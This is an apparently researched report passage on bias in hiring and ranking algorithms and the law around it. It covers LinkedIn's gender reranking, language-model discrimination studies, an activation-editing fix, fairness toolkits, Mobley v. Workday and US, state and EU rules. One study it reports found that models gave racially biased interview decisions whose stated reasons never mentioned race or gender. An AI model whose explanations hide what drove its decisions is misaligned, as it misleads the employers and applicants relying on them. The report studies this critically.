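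Under that rule, a woman who scores 46 gets an interview and a man who scores 54 doesn't, because of their sex. American law would probably treat this as disparate treatment. For employment tests, the ban that Congress passed in 1991 explicitly covers different cut-offs by race or sex as well as adjusted scores. The rule is also hard to apply, because the employer has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and most of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race.

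An agency can avoid the legal problem by moving a single cut-off that applies to everyone, as the attorney general did with PATTERN, but any bias in the scores remains.

### LinkedIn's candidate search

LinkedIn built an output remedy into Recruiter, the service recruiters use to search its hundreds of millions of members. Recruiter ranks the members who match a search, using models trained to predict a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn reorders that list so that each part of it has about the same gender mix as everyone who matched.

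The software first calculates each gender's share, *p*, of the members who meet the recruiter's criteria. It then fills the list from the top. Among the first *k* names, each gender should have at least *k* × *p* places, rounded down, and no more than *k* × *p*, rounded up. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the next place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest scorer among the genders that have not reached their maximum.

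Suppose 60 percent of the matching members are men and 40 percent are women, and the ten highest scores all belong to men, so a ranking by score alone would put no woman in the top ten. LinkedIn's rule gives the first two places to men. It requires at least one woman in the first three (3 × 0.4 = 1.2, rounded down), so the highest-scoring woman is placed third. Women also take the fifth, eighth and tenth places, for a total of four in the top ten.

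LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom, chosen at random, saw reordered results:

| | Ranked by score | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which each gender always had its minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average log ratio of actual to proper share, for the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | | no significant change |
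| Messages that candidates accepted | | no significant change |

A log ratio of −0.259 means the worse-off gender typically had about 77 percent of its proper share of the top 100. Reordering raised that to about 99 percent. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The first two rows mostly confirm that the software worked as designed. The message counts are more informative because they suggest that recruiters found the reordered candidates as worth contacting as before, so the remedy had no visible commercial cost. But Geyik and colleagues do not report the gender of the people whom recruiters messaged, interviewed or hired. A recruiter who prefers men could still skip the women on the list without changing the totals. "Worse-off gender" means whichever gender had less than its share in a given search, so these figures do not show how often that was women.

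The method assumes that everyone who matches the search is qualified and that the pool of matches is fair. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could do a job, but only 800 of the men and 400 of the women list the skill the recruiter typed in. Women are then a third of the pool, and the software will keep them at a third of the list. Anyone kept out of the pool by earlier discrimination, or by a criterion such as ten unbroken years of experience, stays out. If the pool includes many weak matches from one gender, the rule will move some of them up the list.

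LinkedIn applied the method to gender but not race. The version it chose guarantees the minimum shares only for three or fewer groups, though Geyik and colleagues also designed one that works for any number.

They adjusted the output because this works with any model and comes after the site's other filters, which could undo an earlier correction. They also found it easier than removing bias from the training data, where many proxies carry the same information. The drawback is that gender partly determines who appears where, which raises a milder form of the legal problem with separate cut-offs.

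### What the makers of language models have tested

Language models can learn without hiring or lending labels, so there may be no records to reweight. Their developers have mostly tested how answers change when a prompt describes someone from a different demographic group.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name, gives worse or more stereotyped answers to users with some names than to users with others. It argues that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and notes that some screening uses are against the rules. The focus on users is reasonable, because a chatbot that gave women weaker help with job applications could do harm that no single user would notice. But a good result would not show that the model treats applicants fairly when an employer asks it to choose between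 them.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic had a language model write short descriptions of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant parole, make a job offer, approve a mortgage or accept a rental application. They filled in each description with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer yes to each.

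Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. When only names signalled race and gender, the racial advantage was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think first about how to avoid discriminating, removed most of the differences. Anthropic said it did not permit customers to use the model for automated decisions of this kind.

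### When realistic detail defeats the instructions

Any employer can add an instruction not to discriminate to a model's prompt at no cost. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt is more like a real hiring task. Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Marks works at Anthropic.

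Researchers took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They then prompted eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recommend whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs that included a warning against favouring any race "regardless of direction".

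With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates was close to zero in the commercial models and under 2 percentage points in the four open ones. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. With Meta's details, the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, and the gap in Mistral's model rose from 2 points to 11. Across all settings, average gaps reached 12 points, and for some combinations of model, company and instruction they reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

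The cause is unclear. The praise for varied backgrounds on Meta's careers page might have influenced the models, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers removed it, and they also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. Lower approval rates may partly explain the gaps. Mistral's model approved 87 percent of candidates with the bare prompt and 40 percent with the realistic one, which left more room for a preference to show. Lower approval rates can't fully explain the gaps, though, because one of Google's Gemma models still approved about 83 percent and also had a gap.

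At Mistral's approval rate, an 11-point gap would mean that about 45 percent of Black candidates and 34 percent of white candidates got interviews. The impact ratio would be 0.76, below the customary threshold of 0.8.

Asking for reasons first did not reliably help. It removed the gap in the three commercial models when the prompt described Meta, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates. The stated reasons did not help detect the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them by keyword and with another model's help, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at the 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race and gender changed, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one pair, the model judged a long military career transferable when the résumé belonged to Tamika Williams,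 and a reason for doubt when the same résumé belonged to Todd Baker.

The researchers' alternative was to edit what happens inside the model. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long string of numbers, called activations. Race and gender tend to correspond to particular directions among those numbers. Karvonen and Marks found the directions by running the models on Anthropic's 2023 questions and comparing the average activations for, say, Black and white people. Then, while a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to a neutral point along each direction:

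new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If texts about white people average 6 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 2.5. Everything unrelated to that direction stays the same.

The edit worked much better than the instructions. In every setting tested, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also helped when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, or Emory. Deleting names would not have removed that clue. An earlier attempt by other researchers removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

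The edit had side effects that differed by model. The table gives interview rates in the realistic setting and the change in each model's score on a standard test of general knowledge.

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in knowledge score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
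| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |

The edit probably made the smaller Gemma-3 model more lenient in general, although Karvonen and Marks think the changes in interview rates mainly reflect the removal of bias. The model's interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if it had started with gaps of 12 points by both race and gender, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would have added only about 12 points. The interview rate for Mistral's model fell. If its racial gap was about 11 points beforehand, Black candidates' rate fell by about 12 points and white candidates' rate did not rise.

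An employer who pays to use GPT or Claude can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it only on the four open models, which date from 2024 and 2025. They covered one field of work, two races and two genders, and their prompts had no detailed job descriptions. They also did not measure whether the edited models chose better candidates. The finding about instructions has held up in other work, though, including the mortgage tests in *Hidden in the Reasons*.

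### What the tests leave out

Nearly all the figures for these remedies come from the people who built them. Meta's system is the exception. Imana and colleagues tested it from outside and found a drawback that its official targets did not measure. LinkedIn's experiment is the next most useful because it ran on real users at large scale, but LinkedIn designed it and chose which outcomes to publish. The toolkit papers report tests on public datasets, not on actual interview or parole decisions.

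The small losses of accuracy in those papers are believable because many different models can be about equally accurate and still treat groups quite differently, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*. A developer can therefore often pick a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. But a loss that is small on average can matter in particular uses, as with the extra violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted in Broward County.

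Accuracy also means agreement with the recorded labels, and no toolkit can check whether those labels are right. A model that perfectly reproduced the invented company's hiring decisions would select 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women. It would still pass a test of equal error rates, because it would make no errors when judged against the managers' decisions, so a developer who asked Fairlearn to equalise error rates would find nothing to fix. Testing for equal selection rates would expose the problem, but only because the men and women were equally qualified. Where groups really do differ in the outcome, forcing equal rates discards true information, and a developer can't determine from the data alone which case applies. Fairlearn includes a similar warning about job evaluations by biased managers.

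Some remedies also reach equality by making one group worse off without helping anyone, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of qualified women. The developer can equalise the two rates by finding better evidence about the women, or by rejecting another 10 percent of the qualified men at random. Most measures of the gap would be the same either way. The software company Oracle changed its toolkit in April 2024 to avoid such solutions, according to its *Release Notes*. Mistral's interview rates after editing look like levelling down, and so do the results for advertisements where Meta's system reduced the number of viewers in both groups. A developer can easily check for levelling down by reporting each group's rate before and after the remedy, not just the gap between groups.

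### Which tools are still maintained

Fairlearn lists the latest releases of its own and rival toolkits as of June 2026. The table combines this list with notices from Amazon and records from Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software.

| Tool | Origin | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Microsoft | Measures and reduces bias | Released June 2026 |
| Fairness Indicators | Google | Compares a model's performance across groups | Released June 2026, as part of a larger package |
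| AI Fairness 360 | IBM | Measures and reduces bias | Last release April 2024 |
| What-If Tool | Google | Lets developers explore a model's behaviour by group | Last release October 2021 |
| Model Remediation | Google | Contains MinDiff and its companion | Archived, last code March 2023 |
| SageMaker Clarify | Amazon | Measures bias and estimates which inputs drove a prediction | Closed to new customers July 2026 |

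Google still updates the software that measures gaps but has shelved the software that reduced them. Amazon, which abandoned its own biased recruiting tool, sold Clarify to other companies as part of its cloud service. Amazon stopped accepting new Clarify customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it. In its *Clarify availability change*, Amazon explains that the bias measures are standard formulas that customers can compute with a few lines of their own code. That is true, but a company that has to write its own check is probably less likely to run one than a company that has a ready-made one.

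These dates are weak evidence on whether technology firms have cut back on fairness since 2025. Clarify's closure is a clear retreat since then. But the What-If Tool and the code for MinDiff stopped getting updates years earlier, and Fairlearn and Fairness Indicators had new versions in the summer of 2026. Release dates also don't show how many people a firm employs to test its own products, which matters more to applicants than the state of a free toolkit.

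## Who is legally answerable when a model discriminates?

Companies adopted most of these remedies by choice. An applicant who wants to force a change has to bring a discrimination claim, usually against a company whose model is secret.

### Proving disparate impact

Applicants can seldom show that anyone meant to discriminate, so most claims about models rely on disparate impact. Under Title VII, the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, such a claim has up to five steps:

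1. The applicant shows a significant disparity between groups.
2. The applicant identifies the specific practice at issue, such as a screening score.
3. The applicant shows that the practice caused the disparity.
4. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
5. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by naming a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

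A secret model makes the third step especially hard. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply to a company, which interviews 100 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white ones. At least two histories fit those figures:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| History A: model recommends | 250 | 500 |
| History A: recruiters interview 40% of each group | 100 | 200 |
| History B: model recommends | 500 | 500 |
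| History B: recruiters interview 20% and 40% | 100 | 200 |

The applicant needs the model's recommendations for everyone, along with each person's race, to tell whether the model caused the gap (history A) or the recruiters did (history B). Title VII helps somewhat by letting a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This is more useful against an employer than against a vendor that supplied only one part.

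Age claims come under a different law, which gives employers an easier defence. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### How Mobley's claim got past the first stage

The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so a model could have inferred his race and approximate age.

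In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims for race, age and disability proceed. Like the judge in the SafeRent case, she had to take the allegations as true. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) shows how much can rest on inference at this stage. Lin inferred a disparity from Mobley's complete lack of success with many employers whose common link was Workday. She inferred causation from the number and timing of the rejections, his allegations about biased training data, and published work on biased algorithms, including Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool.

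Mobley's run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that more than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But if the jobs were competitive enough that each application had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be 37 percent. The rejections are also not independent, because the employers saw much the same résumé. They gave Lin a reason to let Mobley look for evidence, but they are weak evidence of how the software treats Black applicants as a group.

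Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday. She wrote that even if Workday knew its tools harmed some groups, that awareness would not amount to intent.

### When a vendor counts as an employer

Workday argued that it only sells software and that discrimination law therefore did not cover it. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing who advances. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this.

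Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not responsible, because its program takes no part in the choice. She also rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday is an employment agency, because he had found the vacancies himself.

Lin's best argument was a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, Lin wrote, apparently nobody would be liable for it.

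The ruling does not make every vendor liable. In the CrimSAFE case, CoreLogic avoided liability partly because the property manager chose the settings and made the decision. Workday says its customers do the same, so the outcome may depend on how much of the decision its software makes.

### The age claims and the others

Only the age claims have so far become a group action. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets three conditions for this:

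- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could qualify for the group. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and can report the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She said a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also warned that the group could be enormous, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to keep people from learning about the case.

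Preliminary approval requires little evidence, and its only direct effect is that people receive notice and can join. Lin did not decide whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

In March 2026 she ruled that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reported that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had decided the opposite. In July she denied Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

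Mobley's race claim has continued since 2024. In November 2025 he asked to add three more plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's employment discrimination law. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim that the tools discriminate against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

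In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve class actions, which would include everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The claims now stand as follows:

| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age | Preliminary collective of more than 15,000 people, which Workday wants to break up; class action also requested |
| Race (Black applicants) | Proceeding; class action requested |
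| Sex | Proceeding; class action requested |
| Disability | Proceeding; class action requested |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024, but plaintiffs may ask to restore it if they find evidence |

### Workday's defence, and the evidence nobody can see

No court has found Workday's tools biased. The company denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its technology considers only job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring. A tool that ignores race can still have a disparate impact, because qualifications and employment history can act as proxies for race.

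Workday also said that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had chosen it and used the test results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive that privilege by mentioning the tests in public. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. A company can then advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people who say they were harmed.

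Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. But she ordered Workday to produce reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says the case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because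 the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the tools caused any disparity.

If that description of the expert's evidence is accurate, it is a serious problem for the age claim, which needs proof of both disparity and causation. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. When almost every application fails, this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. It also doesn't compare older applicants with younger ones, or Black applicants with white ones. Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

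### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's case in 2024, but the federal government now opposes disparate-impact claims like his. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to eliminate this form of liability as far as the law allows.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims. Private lawsuits therefore continue. What has changed is which cases the government brings and which rules it keeps:

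- **Employment.** In September 2025 the commission moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Those workers could still sue on their own. It also plans to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines that contain the 0.8 threshold.
- **Housing.** In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts.
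- **Lending.** In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which federal credit law would not cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never settled that question, so the regulator's view matters more here than in housing.
- **Criminal justice.** In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for bodies that receive federal money, which include many police and corrections departments. Private citizens already could not sue under those rules, so the repeal removed a tool that only the government could use. People can still bring constitutional claims, as Eric Loomis did without success.

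Supporters of the retreat argue that if any statistical gap can lead to a lawsuit, employers will protect themselves by adjusting their results by race, which would itself be disparate treatment. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that disparate-impact law might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection for this reason. The argument has some support, because HireVue and pymetrics said they made adjustments to close such gaps. Those adjustments also reduced the legal pressure to validate their tests. Groups may also differ in relevant qualifications, and defending a valid test in court is expensive.

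Opponents of ending disparate-impact liability can answer that a gap between groups doesn't lose a case by itself, because the employer can still defend its test. They also have a strong argument that liability for software shouldn't depend on intent, because a model has no intentions and its developers may not know what it has learned. In *Mobley*, the court dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Without disparate-impact liability, a hiring model that rejected Black applicants for irrelevant reasons could be lawful as long as nobody meant it to discriminate.

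I think the opponents have the better argument about secret models, although the supporters identify a real incentive. Requiring vendors to validate their tests would address that incentive more directly than abandoning enforcement. The retreat from enforcement also removes a practical advantage. The commission can demand company records during an investigation, before anyone sues, while Mobley has spent years trying to get comparable data.

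### State and city rules

Several states and New York City have their own rules, which differ widely in what they demand:

| Place | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 (enforcement) | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants |
| California | October 2025 | Existing discrimination law covers automated decisions; employers keep the records for four years |
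| Illinois | January 2026 | No AI use that has a discriminatory effect; no postcodes as a proxy for protected groups; notice to workers and applicants |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |

New York's law requires employers to publish selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex, but it doesn't require them to do anything about a low ratio. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can avoid an audit by deciding that its recruiters still make the real choice. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data and pooled results in the audits that do exist, which limits what applicants can learn from them.

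Enforcement has also been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but the city relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years, according to the state comptroller's December 2025 audit. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

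Illinois law goes further by prohibiting the discriminatory effect itself, and it applies regardless of what federal agencies decide about disparate impact. But applicants still have to prove the effect, and the law doesn't require the regular published audits that might help them.

California's rules make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant evidence when someone sues. This gives companies a reason to disclose good results, since they can hardly rely on tests they keep privileged. Separate privacy rules will require many larger businesses to tell people about significant automated decisions from January 2027, and in some cases to let them opt out.

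Connecticut's provision mainly removes doubt about whether employers are liable when hiring software discriminates. Federal law already prevents employers from escaping liability by delegating hiring to someone else, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls the provision the strictest on employer liability in any state, which seems overstated.

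Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The state delayed that law until the end of June 2026, then replaced it. The replacement appears to rely on notice, explanations and human review instead of a general duty of care, and to apply only from January 2027. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out the 2024 law and suggested that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers.

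### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers before anyone has to prove harm. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or assess job applicants, including by targeting job advertisements, or if police use them to assess whether someone will offend. Developers must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, whereas American vendors often lack such data.

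An employer that uses a high-risk system must tell applicants that it is in use and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy one. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

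Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and law enforcement. Since February 2025, however, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A score such as COMPAS or PATTERN would probably fall outside the ban, because it also uses the person's criminal record.

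The Act doesn't replace discrimination law, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation still has to rely on national equality law, as the complainants against Meta did in the Netherlands. In that case, evidence of unequal results was enough to make Meta explain itself, whereas Mobley still has to prove what Workday's software did.
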